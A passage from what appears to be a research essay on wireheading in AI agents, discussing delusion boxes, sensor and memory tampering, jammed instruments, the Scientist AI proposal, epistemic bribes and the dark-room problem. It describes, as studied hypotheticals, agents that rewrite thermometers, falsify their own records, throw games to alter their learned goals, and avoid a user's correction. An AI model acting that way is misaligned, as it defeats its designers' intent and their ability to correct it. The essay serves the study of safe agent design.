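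That reason comes from the 1% chance of error. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. It would have no reason either to use the box or to avoid it.

Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown this only for examples, not for any broad class of agents. A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe something the agent will later find in that model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent again faces the problem of knowing what a learned variable is about, because it has to work out which part of its model represents John Smith and which part represents his health. If it finds no match, it may fail.

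Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, state the contrast in two formulas. A reward agent values an action by the reward it expects to observe, and a utility agent by the states it expects to bring about:

reward agent: Σ P(state | action) × P(reward | state) × reward  
utility agent: Σ P(state | action) × u(state)

A chess program built as a reward agent could do well by changing its sensors so that they always report a win. One built as a utility agent would have to win the game, because its formula doesn't include the reported reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Nozick's thought experiment and conclude that the reward agent would enter the experience machine and the utility agent would not.

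Their appendix shows that this is too simple, because the state of the world includes the agent's own sensors, and a utility function can score those too. For example, a function could assign the highest utility to any state in which the reward sensor reads 1. An agent with that function would be a utility agent by the second formula but would still tamper with its sensor. Everitt and Hutter therefore require the utility function to ignore the part of the state that describes the tampering. The same point applies to beliefs, since a system can model its own memory and have a utility function that scores what is stored there.

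People also care about their own states of mind, along with other things. Tomasik (2014) imagines a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children, and a version of Nozick's machine that would make her believe her whole family was perfectly happy. Suppose she has 6 units of happiness outside the machine and would have 10 inside, while each child would fall from 8 units to 2 without her. Staying out is worth 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 to her, and going in is worth 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. She refuses, although she knows she would be delighted once inside. If the machine offered her 13 units instead of 10, she would choose to go in, knowing that her children would be worse off.

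### Heating a room or rewriting the thermometer

Suppose a room is at 15°C and an agent wants it to be at 20°C in an hour. The agent could switch on a heater, which it expects to work 90% of the time. If the heater fails, the room will stay cold. The room also has an accurate thermometer, which the agent trusts. The agent could rewrite the thermometer's software so that it always shows 20°C. Or it could rewrite the software and then replace its record of doing so with a false record of having switched on the heater.

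The table gives the agent's forecasts for each plan, as probabilities. The last column is an average over what might happen.

| Plan | The room will be at 20°C | The thermometer will show 20°C | The agent will believe the room is at 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the heater | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rewrite the thermometer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rewrite it and falsify the record | 0% | 100% | 100% |

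If the agent scores each plan by its present forecast of the room, using the heater scores 90%, while rewriting the thermometer and falsifying the record scores 0%. If it scores each plan by what it will later believe about the room, the heater still scores 90%, but the tampering scores 100%. An agent scored on the thermometer reading wouldn't need to falsify the record.

An agent that wants to believe the room is at 20°C gains nothing by changing only the thermometer's display. It would remember the change and conclude that the room was still cold. A goal about beliefs is therefore harder to satisfy by trickery than a goal about observations, because the agent has to deceive itself as well as tamper with its sensor. Tomasik points out that people find this difficult. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach, since it can't directly control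 the brain connections that store its beliefs. A program might be able to edit its own memory much more easily.

In the heater row, the room forecast and the average later belief are both 90%, because the agent expects to end up certain that the room is warm in 90% of cases and certain that it is cold in the other 10%. Whenever an agent expects to learn honestly, the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The two ways of scoring the room disagree only when a plan would interfere with how the agent forms its beliefs.

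To avoid rewarding self-deception, a designer could base the score on the belief that the agent's *present* model would form from the complete record of what the agent did and saw. In the third plan, that record includes the rewriting, so the score would be 0%. Everitt and colleagues analyse such a design, based on Hibbard's proposal, and find that the agent's behaviour depends on how it plans for changes to its model. Suppose its belief state is a pair of numbers, the probability of "warm" followed by the probability of "cold". If retraining swapped their order, a fixed reward function that read the first number would start to reward cold rooms. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the retraining, but one that planned as though it would keep its present model would not have this reason to interfere.

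Even this second version works only if the reward function reads the belief state correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done its task. The objective is still a belief goal, so if the thermometer jammed at 20°C without the agent knowing, the agent could get a perfect score in a cold room.

### The objection that every goal is inside the machine

One objection is that a program can only evaluate a plan using numbers in its memory, not the world itself. Even Hibbard's utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model. So perhaps every goal anyone can build is a goal about internal representations, and changing those representations would satisfy it.

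Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this under the post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. Their example was a program that makes paperclips inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The computer running the program is also made of these cells, and some of them store the definition of its goal. One critic argued that the program could send a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, into those cells and change them so that the goal counted as achieved. He said the designers' dislike of this solution would not make it invalid.

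A defender of the program compared it to one that searches for a whole number satisfying an equation. Printing a certain number might damage the computer and change the equation stored there, but that number still wouldn't solve the original equation, so the search would pass over it. Another commenter added that the program's model can represent paperclips separately from the program's picture of them, and that its goal can refer to the paperclips themselves.

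This reply is right about how such a program chooses. All nine figures in the thermometer table are internal representations that the same model calculates in the same memory, but they rank the plans differently because they represent different things. An agent's score isn't necessarily about the representations used to compute it. A traveller can only plan her route with a map, but redrawing the map won't get her to her destination. The objection does succeed against agents whose score is about a register, a reading or a belief.

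According to Tomasik, an agent that wireheads evaluates its utility after acting, when it may already have rewritten its utility function or beliefs, while an agent that avoids wireheading evaluates the action beforehand, using its current utility function and beliefs. The second agent would see that faking the maximum reward would stop it from improving the world further, so it would count the fake as a serious loss. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same explanation for why he does not become a meth addict. His model predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

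Timing can't be the whole answer, because every agent that plans evaluates its plans before it acts. Suppose an agent wants to believe that the room is warm. It uses its present model to predict what it will believe in an hour, correctly foresees that a false record would make it certain, and chooses the false record. A doctor who wants to believe that his patient is cured can do the same when a colleague offers him a forged test result. So judging plans by the present model protects a goal about the room because the agent forecasts the state of the room. If the goal is about a later belief, the same accurate foresight can help the agent find a way to deceive itself.

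The critic on the forum also asked the harder question of whether the program could distinguish two events that would leave its map in the same state. It couldn't afterwards, but an agent may be able to beforehand, when it is choosing which event to cause. The third plan would leave the agent as sure of a warm room as a working heater would. But while the agent is choosing, its model predicts a cold room under the third plan and probably a warm one under the heater plan. A world goal can guide this choice even though the agent couldn't later tell that it had chosen badly.

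The paperclip program is also a very simple example. It starts with a complete and accurate model of its universe, takes no input, and stops after a single output. The example shows that a goal computed inside a machine can be about something outside it, but not whether an agent that keeps learning and modifying itself would keep such a goal.

### Mistaken models and learned goals

An agent that judges every plan by a forecast of the world can still be wrong about the world. Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Tomasik adds that an agent might wirehead by accident, through a bad update to its beliefs or a change to its own code whose effects it failed to foresee. If our heating agent believed that the display *was* the temperature of the room, it would rewrite the software because its model would forecast a warm room. A world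 goal gives the agent a reason to correct such an error if it suspects one, but doesn't reveal the error.

An agent may also be wrong about what its designers want, in which case judging plans by its present reward function can make matters worse. Everitt and colleagues use a grid world where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also reach tiles that change the function. A standard reward-seeker changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges its plans by its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third design also uses the present function, but plans as though that function will control all its later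 actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Designers often can't write down the right utility function at all, and would like the agent to learn it from a signal. This brings the problem back in another place. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess-playing agent that is unsure what its task is. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. By its present beliefs, losing has an expected value of

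2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so it should prefer the neutral result. But suppose that it can lose on purpose and also set its reward sensor to 1. It will then observe a reward of 1 for losing and conclude that losing was the goal all along. By that later belief, the plan is worth 1. An agent that scores its plans in this way will throw the game.

The agent here has a utility function over the state of the board and tries to learn the right one. It goes wrong because it uses its later belief about the goal to score a plan that would corrupt that belief. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions that, on average, leave the agent's beliefs about its goal unchanged, a condition they adapt from Stuart Armstrong's principle of "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn from what it sees, but it can't plan to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction,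 and losing is again worth −1/3. They prove this only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how a designer should choose the initial probabilities.

Any agent that learns its goal from a signal therefore has something like a goal about its own beliefs, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. It might care about the world and still have a reason to make itself believe that its goal is a state of the world that is easier to reach.

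### What counts as wireheading for a belief goal

These cases make it harder to say what wireheading is. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines it as an agent's use of access to its own sensors, reward function or beliefs, which an agent that can affect only the external world would lack. In the paper's example for beliefs, a cleaning robot rewarded for *seeing* little dirt can close its eyes. Basing the reward on how much dirt the robot *believes* there is prevents this, because closing its eyes gives it no evidence that the room is clean. But the robot could instead edit the belief in its memory, or replace the rule that turns observations into beliefs with one that always concludes the room is spotless. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether proper Bayesian updating would remove the incentive. The thermometer example suggests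 that it would not, at least for a robot that can reach its own memory, because updating correctly on evidence doesn't stop the robot from planning to destroy that evidence.

A definition based on which part the agent changes doesn't separate repairing a faulty sensor from sabotaging a working one, as its proponents acknowledge. This matters for a system meant to gain knowledge, because much of its job is repairing and improving its instruments. Everitt and colleagues instead look at the relation between observations and the facts that matter for the task, and call it tampering when the agent changes this relation beyond its intended range. Turning a camera to look at another wall is within that range, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens is not. This approach handles repairs better, but it requires someone to specify what the designers intended.

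If the intended goal is a warm room, a falsified record that makes the agent certain of warmth is plainly wireheading, because the room isn't actually warm. But if the objective as written is only that the agent believe the room is warm, the falsified record fully achieves it. Only the designers' goal is unmet, because they wanted a warm room but specified a belief about one.

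## Can a system that seeks information fool itself?

The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone because it can't learn anything from a message it wrote itself. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said more generally that an agent can easily fake a reward, but knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he wasn't sure.

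If he is right, designers could give a system a goal that concerns only its own beliefs and still rely on it to prefer working instruments to broken ones. Part of the claim follows from the mathematics of correct updating, but the rest depends on design details that are easy to get wrong.

### What correct updating rules out

Suppose a doctor is 50% sure that his patient is cured and would like to be surer. He can't find a test that he expects, on average, to raise his confidence, as long as he updates correctly. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write Bayes's rule in a form that makes the reason easy to see. When a result arrives, the agent multiplies its probability for each hypothesis by

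P(result | hypothesis) / P(result)

To find the average later belief, we weight each possible result by P(result). This cancels the bottom of the fraction and leaves

average later belief = P(hypothesis) × Σ P(result | hypothesis) = P(hypothesis)

because the probabilities of all the possible results, given any one hypothesis, add up to 1. With a test that is right 90% of the time, the doctor expects to end up 90% sure of a cure half the time and 10% sure the other half, which averages 50%.

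He can still choose a test that makes him more likely to reach a particular level of confidence. Suppose a more lenient test reports a recovery for every patient who has recovered and for 25% of those who are still ill. It has a 62.5% chance of reporting a recovery, which would make him 80% sure of a cure. Otherwise he will know that the patient is ill. His average confidence in a cure is still 50%, but if he only wants to be at least 80% sure, this test gives him a 62.5% chance of succeeding, while the other gives him 50%. No test can do better than 62.5%, since a higher chance of being at least 80% sure would push the average above 50%.

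An information-seeker's goal doesn't favor any particular hypothesis, so it can expect its uncertainty to fall. But only results that are more likely under one hypothesis than another can reduce that uncertainty. If a result is equally likely under all of them, the fraction above equals 1 and the agent's beliefs don't change. Orseau's claim rests on this mathematics, which applies to anything the agent writes into its own observations.

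But the average is the agent's own forecast, based on its own model. Someone who knows that an instrument always reads "theory A" can predict that an agent who trusts it will become surer of A. So other people, or a fault, can still push the agent's beliefs in a predictable direction.

### Two instruments, one of them jammed

Suppose a laboratory has two instruments for deciding between theories A and B, which are equally likely. One is right 90% of the time. The other has jammed and always reads "theory A". The table shows the score in bits for one reading from each instrument, under three scoring methods. The "belief register" is the part of the system's memory that stores its probabilities.

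| How the system computes the score | Working instrument | Jammed instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain, using a model that includes the jam | 0.53 | 0 |
| Expected information gain, using a model that assumes both instruments work | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fall in the entropy of the belief register, after an update that trusts the reading | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the top row, the system knows that the jammed instrument would read "theory A" whichever theory was true, so it expects to stay at 50/50 and gain nothing. In the other two rows, the system ends up with a 90/10 belief whichever instrument it uses, so the instruments score equally before subtracting the resources they use. If the working instrument uses up a sample worth 0.10 bits and the jammed one needs only electricity worth 0.02, the system chooses the jammed one because it scores 0.51 and the working one scores 0.43.

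The middle row shows an ordinary mistake, and telling the system about the jam corrects it, but this may not help in the bottom row. Suppose one part of the system plans experiments and has information about the jam, while another part updates the register and treats every reading as 90% reliable. The planner correctly predicts that the jammed instrument will leave the register at 90/10 and that this will score 0.53 bits. If the planner's only objective is the score, it has no reason to pass on the information about the jam.

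A system can fool itself this way without a planner. A designer might reward it after each experiment for the measured drop in its uncertainty and let it learn by trial and error. Training would then favour whichever instrument produced the larger drop at the lower cost. But the jammed instrument would make the system's beliefs less accurate, lowering the log probability of the true theory by 0.74 bits on average.

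When the system takes several readings, the jammed instrument earns more than the working one even if they cost the same. If the system treats three readings of "theory A" as independent, its register rises to 99.9% and it earns 0.98 bits. Three readings from the working instrument disagree 27% of the time, which leaves the system less sure, so they earn 0.86 bits on average.

King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest" and doesn't try to deceive the experimenter, as a rival in business or war might. But if a system tries a hundred instruments and keeps the ones that settle its register fastest, it will tend to keep the ones with jammed dials. The effect is much the same as if an opponent had put them there, even though nobody is trying to deceive the system.

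### A model with room for faults

The system doesn't have to know about the jam in advance. Suppose it starts with a 1% suspicion that its instrument has jammed at A, and otherwise takes the instrument to be right 90% of the time. Three readings of "theory A" make it 98.5% sure of A. A fourth "A" would make it very slightly less sure, because a jam would then be more likely. A "B" would rule out the jam and raise its confidence in A to 98.8%. On average, a fourth reading would give it less than 0.0001 bits of information about which theory is true.

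The system can expect to learn much more by opening the casing to see whether the instrument has jammed. There is a 2.7% chance that it has, in which case the system would go back to 50/50 between the theories. Otherwise it could be 99.9% sure of A. The expected gain is 0.07 bits, so the system should open the casing before it takes another reading. If it never looked and the readings never varied, it would think a jam more likely than not after 38 readings, and after 100 it would be back to almost exactly 50/50.

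The parent who wanted only to feel good had no reason to ask the school to phone her about needs she had missed. An information-seeker that allows for faults has a reason to look for them, because its doubts about the instrument add to its doubts about the theories. It will even risk a large loss of confidence to resolve these doubts. But if it had assigned zero probability to a jam, it would see no value in opening the casing, and a million identical readings would not convince it that the instrument had jammed.

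The system's own memory raises the same problem. Suppose it could write "99% theory A" straight into its belief register. This would score 0.92 bits if the score were calculated from the register, but zero if it were calculated from the system's present model, because the system could write the same thing whichever theory was true.

A system could also cheat by forgetting. Over many steps, information gains add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. A system that erased a result from memory would lose 0.53 bits and gain them back by reading the result again, for a total of zero. But if the designers scored only the experiments and ignored what happened between them, the erasing would not lower the score. The system could then score another 0.53 bits every time it forgot and reread the same notebook page.

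Orseau's argument also depends on the agent having a reliable memory. He told Muehlhauser that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing if its environment rewrote its memory. He pointed out that robots, like people, may lose their memories after a collision, and that a program's code is easier to tamper with than a brain. So the immunity he argues for applies only to an agent whose record of its past is safe from interference, including by the agent itself.

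### The pull of static

Orseau found a different weakness in his 2011 agent. It worked only in deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. He said that in a world with chance events, the agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

The cause lies in the utility function. Aslanides and colleagues compare a function that rewards surprise with one that rewards information:

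surprise: u = −log₂ ξ(observation)  
information: u = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

Here H is entropy, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the probability that the agent gave the observation beforehand, averaged over all its hypotheses:

ξ(observation) = Σ P(hypothesis) × P(observation | hypothesis)

Ring and Orseau's agent used a version of the surprise function without the logarithm, which also gives higher scores to less probable observations.

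An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis involves chance. In a deterministic world, only ignorance makes observations hard to predict, so seeking surprise is a good way to learn. When chance is involved, the two functions can differ completely. The table gives their average values in bits.

| Observation | Surprise | Information |
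|---|---|---|
| First reading from the 90% instrument | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Second reading from the same instrument | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Toss of a coin known to be fair | 1.00 | 0 |
| Roll of a die known to be fair | 2.58 | 0 |
| One frame of static, with 1,000 random black or white dots | 1,000 | 0 |

A surprise-seeker would be indifferent between the coin and the first reading, but would prefer the coin after that. It would prefer the television to any of the others.

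Orseau said that one could well consider this "self-delusion", though the agent needn't believe anything false. It may know that the static is random and that it will learn nothing from it. Its designers used surprise as a sign of learning, but the agent found a way to be surprised without learning. It has stopped learning about the world without being wrong about it, unlike the system with the jammed instrument.

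In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter repaired the agent by giving it the information function instead. They showed that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps. Orseau explained in the interview that an agent whose only goal was to predict its future might jump into such a trap if all its observations there would be the same whatever it did. An information-seeking agent avoids the trap because it would have nothing left to learn there.

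Aslanides and colleagues tested these agents in small simulated mazes. In one set-up, the agent knew the layout of a 10 × 10 grid but not which tile held a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time. Once the surprise-seekers found the dispenser, its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left, so they stayed beside it. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

The total each agent can earn helps explain the difference. An information-seeker that considers 100 locations equally likely has 6.64 bits of uncertainty, so it can never earn more than that from finding the dispenser. A surprise-seeker earns 0.81 bits each time the machine pays or fails to pay, so its total passes 6.64 bits after nine steps and can keep growing for as long as the machine runs.

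In a harder version, the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze. The information-seeker explored much more of it than the surprise-seekers did. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

Noise can still hold an information-seeking agent's attention for a while if the agent doesn't know what kind of noise it is. If a coin could have any bias, with all biases equally likely, the first toss gives on average 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, the next one gives about 0.007 bits. How quickly the attraction fades depends on which patterns the agent thinks the noise might contain.

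Small details of the formula can also change which action the agent prefers. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a surprise-seeker that doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. The first action shows 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but 90% of the time the world ends and the agent sees nothing. The second action shows 0 in both worlds and ends them half the time. The agent can learn which world it is in only by taking the first action, but the formula gives that action 0.43 bits and the second 0.5. This happens because the formula counts uncertainty about whether anything will appear as if it were worth resolving. Leike and Hutter recommend rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations so that they add up to 1. The first action then scores 1 bit and the second scores 0.

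The 2013 repair removes the attraction to noise, but it doesn't alone protect against a jammed instrument. Orseau and colleagues concentrate on an agent that considers every computable environment, including those with jammed dials. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online guide to these agents, lists the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers. A practical system considers far fewer environments. If the dial works in all of them, the information function gives the jammed dial 0.53 bits, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

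### Leaving the tampering out

Bengio and colleagues anticipated some of this in their 2025 Scientist AI proposal, warning that an AI designing real experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". They propose leaving such hacking out of the experiment's scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans. A plan to write "99% theory A" into the system's memory would then score nothing, because that world doesn't contain the memory.

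The proposal also computes the score from the model's probabilities for simulated results, so the system never gets credit just because its register ended up confident. To train the network that estimates information gain, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to its current beliefs, and simulates a result as if that theory were true. It then divides the probability of the result under that theory by its overall probability, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. The score again averages 0.53 bits for the working instrument. For an instrument that the model represents as jammed, both probabilities are 1, so the score is always zero.

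But the remedy assumes that designers can exclude tampering from the hypothetical world while keeping the instrument's faults. If they stipulated that nothing in that world ever interferes with a sensor, the model could not represent a jam, and the jammed instrument would score 0.53 bits again. Suppose a proposed experiment would heat the dial until it stuck. A model that included the effect of heat on dials would predict worthless readings, but one that ruled out all interference would recommend the experiment. The hypothetical world has to exclude the system's power over its evidence while keeping all the other ways in which evidence goes wrong, and the stuck dial is both a result of the system's own action and an ordinary instrument fault.

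An experiment might also harm the system by accident, for example by drawing so much power that it shuts down the computers the system runs on or corrupts their memory. The system makes its forecast for a hypothetical world in which no experiment can affect those computers, so the forecast would miss the damage. The remedy therefore removes the system's reason to seek a shortcut by altering its own memory, but it also keeps the system from seeing when a plan would alter that memory unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system check experiments for danger, and this copy would need a model of the world that includes the computers.

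Hypothetical questions can also pose a mathematical problem. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the assumed scenario contradicts what the system already knows, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero, so any answer would fit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem for scenarios that contradict the training data. A system that had read thousands of pages about its own role in the laboratory might have trouble with the assumption that it had no influence there. Fornasiere and colleagues, who use a related kind of hypothetical question to stop the system from steering events through its predictions, write that getting accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

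The network that estimates information gain can also be wrong. The proposal uses this network's estimates to train a second network, which suggests experiments more often the more informative they seem. If the second network suggested experiments in proportion to their estimated gain, and the first mistakenly estimated 0.9 bits for a worthless experiment, the second would suggest that experiment 63% of the time and the working instrument 37%. The system hasn't tampered with anything, and the hypothetical world doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the estimate.

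Finally, the remedy covers the planning of experiments but not the use of their results. In the proposal, people carry out the experiments and add the results to the system's data before the next round. The effect of a jammed dial on that round depends partly on how they record the reading. If they write "the dial read A", the record is true, and the system can still consider whether the dial was faulty. If they write "the sample is of type A" instead, the record may be false, and a system that accepts it as fact can't correct for the dial. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows direct measurements to enter the data as facts.

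They also train the predictor on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from what happens after it answers, so it can't learn by trial and error to favour jammed instruments. The predictor can still be wrong, and their definition of honesty allows mistakes caused by poor data or a poor model. An honest predictor with a jammed dial in its data could be as sure of theory A as one that had learned to seek out jammed dials. But if its model allowed for jams, it would still assign some value to opening the casing.

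## Can wanting accurate beliefs give a reason to change the world?

An accuracy score, unlike an entropy score, falls when a jammed dial makes a system confident in the wrong theory. But accuracy is a match between a belief and a fact, so changing either one can produce it. Someone who believes his garage is empty when there is a car in it can end up with an accurate belief by changing his mind or by moving the car out.

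In the examples so far, the facts about the theories and infections were mostly settled already, and the system only had to find them out. A forecaster makes claims about future events, which she may be able to influence.

### The cost of a fair coin

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gives and the truth. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a perfect score is 0.

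Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If she gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, her penalty is 0.25 either way. If she forecasts 1, her penalty is 0 for heads and 1 for tails, or 0.5 on average. She does best by giving the true chance. But if she can replace the coin with a two-headed one and forecast 1, her penalty is 0.

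For an event with chance p and a forecast of q, the average penalty is

expected penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when her forecast equals the chance. The second part comes from the event, and is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty. Better judgement can reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, she has to learn more about this particular toss, perhaps by filming the coin in the air, or change the coin.

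A two-tailed coin would suit her just as well, since she could forecast 0 and again receive no penalty. The logarithmic score from earlier examples divides in the same way, and under it a fair coin carries a penalty of one bit.

### Beliefs that change the facts

In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves described people whose beliefs influence the facts those beliefs are about. Her cases challenge accuracy-first epistemology, which holds that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that we should follow the rules of rational belief because doing so is a good way to have accurate beliefs.

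One of her characters, Bob, is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals the probability he gives it. If that probability is y, his expected penalty is y(1 − y). At y = 0.5 the penalty is 0.25, as for the fair coin. It is zero if he is certain he will succeed or certain he will fall, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer succeeding to falling.

Alice hopes for a promotion, but her boss is insecure and prefers people who lack confidence. Her chance of promotion is 1 minus the probability she assigns to it. If she is certain she will be promoted, she won't be, and her penalty for inaccuracy is 1. Her best choice is to assign a probability of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25.

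In the hardest case, a child is playing in plain view in front of Emily, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child is *not* there, all ten will come out.

Emily's inaccuracy is the sum of her squared errors for the eleven children. If she believes that the child she sees exists, her error is 0 for that child and at least 0.25 for each of the other ten, so the total is at least 2.5. If she denies that the first child exists, her error is 1 for that child and 0 for the rest, because she can be certain, correctly, that they will all come out. Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe". With only three children in the summerhouse, believing what she sees could give a total of 0.75, so taking the bribe would make her less accurate overall.

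It seems plainly irrational for Emily to deny what she can see, but Greaves argued that any plausible accuracy-first theory implies that she should. Joyce and Weatherson point out that this is the only one of Greaves's cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses. Consequentialism here is the idea that we should judge beliefs by how much good they secure.

### Judging a belief and judging an act

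Konek and Levinstein reply that accuracy-first theorists can reject the bribe if they distinguish a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in her record.

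Actions are good if they make the world match what we want, and beliefs are good if they match the world. If a detective's record of a man's shopping wrongly listed butter, she could make it true by slipping a packet into his basket, but that would not be good detective work. Konek and Levinstein compare changing the world to fit a belief with buying your partner socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks.

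The two kinds of evaluation use different probabilities:

state: Σ P(world) × penalty of the belief in that world  
act: Σ P(world if she adopted the belief) × penalty of the belief in that world

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She can see that a more accurate set of beliefs than hers exists: certainty about the ten children, together with the belief that the first child is there. She can't adopt it, because if she believed the first child was there, the others would become less likely to come out. Konek and Levinstein still consider her irrational, because by her own best estimate her present beliefs are not the most accurate ones. The table compares the two evaluations in each case.

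| Person | Most accurate belief to adopt | Beliefs that pass as rational states |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, at the chasm | Certain success or certain failure | Any probability |
| Alice, hoping for promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emily, in the garden | The child in front is not there | The child in front is there |

The reply implies that Emily should hold beliefs that she knows will turn out less accurate than others she could have adopted. In some cases, it implies that she should hold no belief at all. If Alice's boss were sure to promote her when her confidence in being promoted was below 50% and sure to refuse otherwise, she would judge any probability she settled on to be wrong. Konek and Levinstein accept this and attribute it to the situation, since people can also face practical choices in which every option is irrational.

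This is persuasive as an account of rational belief. But Konek and Levinstein also agree that if Emily wants *only* accuracy, taking the bribe is the best way to get it, and that is the point that matters for a designer. They add that mental acts are not special here. We could equally judge building the Large Hadron Collider, reading a sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal by how much accuracy it would bring. That would be a practical evaluation, they write, "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie."

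So a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on the accuracy of its beliefs has a practical goal like any other, and may have reason to do almost anything in the world that makes its beliefs and the facts agree. The philosophers disagree about whether to call the resulting beliefs rational, but not about what such a system would do.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists face a related problem with theories that treat the brain as a predictor. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things stay alive by minimising free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are. Surprise here means improbability, measured as in the previous section. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, explains that a creature can reduce a mismatch with the world by changing either its mind or the world. It might revise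 its belief when what looked like an apple turns out to be a frog, or open a window when the room is too warm.

Critics object that a creature like this should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary, but a creature that expects a rich and changing environment will find the darkness very surprising and will leave.

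Suppose an animal expects darkness 1% of the time and otherwise expects one of 16 equally likely outdoor scenes. Each outdoor scene then carries 4.0 bits of surprise and darkness carries 6.6, so the animal minimizes surprise by staying outside. If we ignored its expectations and measured only how much its sensations varied, we would get 4 bits outside and zero in a dark room.

But the animal could instead change its expectations. Once it expected darkness more than one time in 17 (about 6%), darkness would surprise it less than any outdoor scene. A few days in the room might teach it to expect that much. The answer therefore works only if some of the animal's expectations don't change with experience. Friston says evolution supplies suitable expectations, and points out that some animals do live in caves.

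If a creature holds an expectation despite contrary evidence and acts to fulfil it, the expectation functions as a desire. Lundh reports the example of a fish, which has to stay in water to survive. The theory describes its preference for water as a belief that it is likely to be in water. If a fish on a riverbank corrected this belief instead of trying to get back to the water, it would no longer be surprised to be on land, but it would die.

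Thornton, the information theorist, worries that the principle becomes true by definition if we can credit a creature with whatever expectations fit its behaviour. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, all built to minimise surprise. One treats patches of plain colour as improbable, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. Another knows about football and flees when it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch. All four follow the same rule but behave differently because their expectations differ. Friston replies that selection, or a designer, would favour the camera whose model suited its surroundings. He accepts that it is a tautology to say that creatures which frequent unsurprising states are often in them, but he thinks the theory explains how they manage it.

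More recent versions make the preferences explicit. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that an agent without preferences reaches minimum free energy when its model fits the world, while an agent with preferences must also obtain the sensations it prefers. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) keep the agent's preferred observations separate from its beliefs about hidden states, so the agent can believe it is in a dark room while wanting to be somewhere else. Its preferences are then enough to make it leave the room, without a wish for accurate beliefs.

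*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives a current formula for scoring a plan, in which lower is better:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

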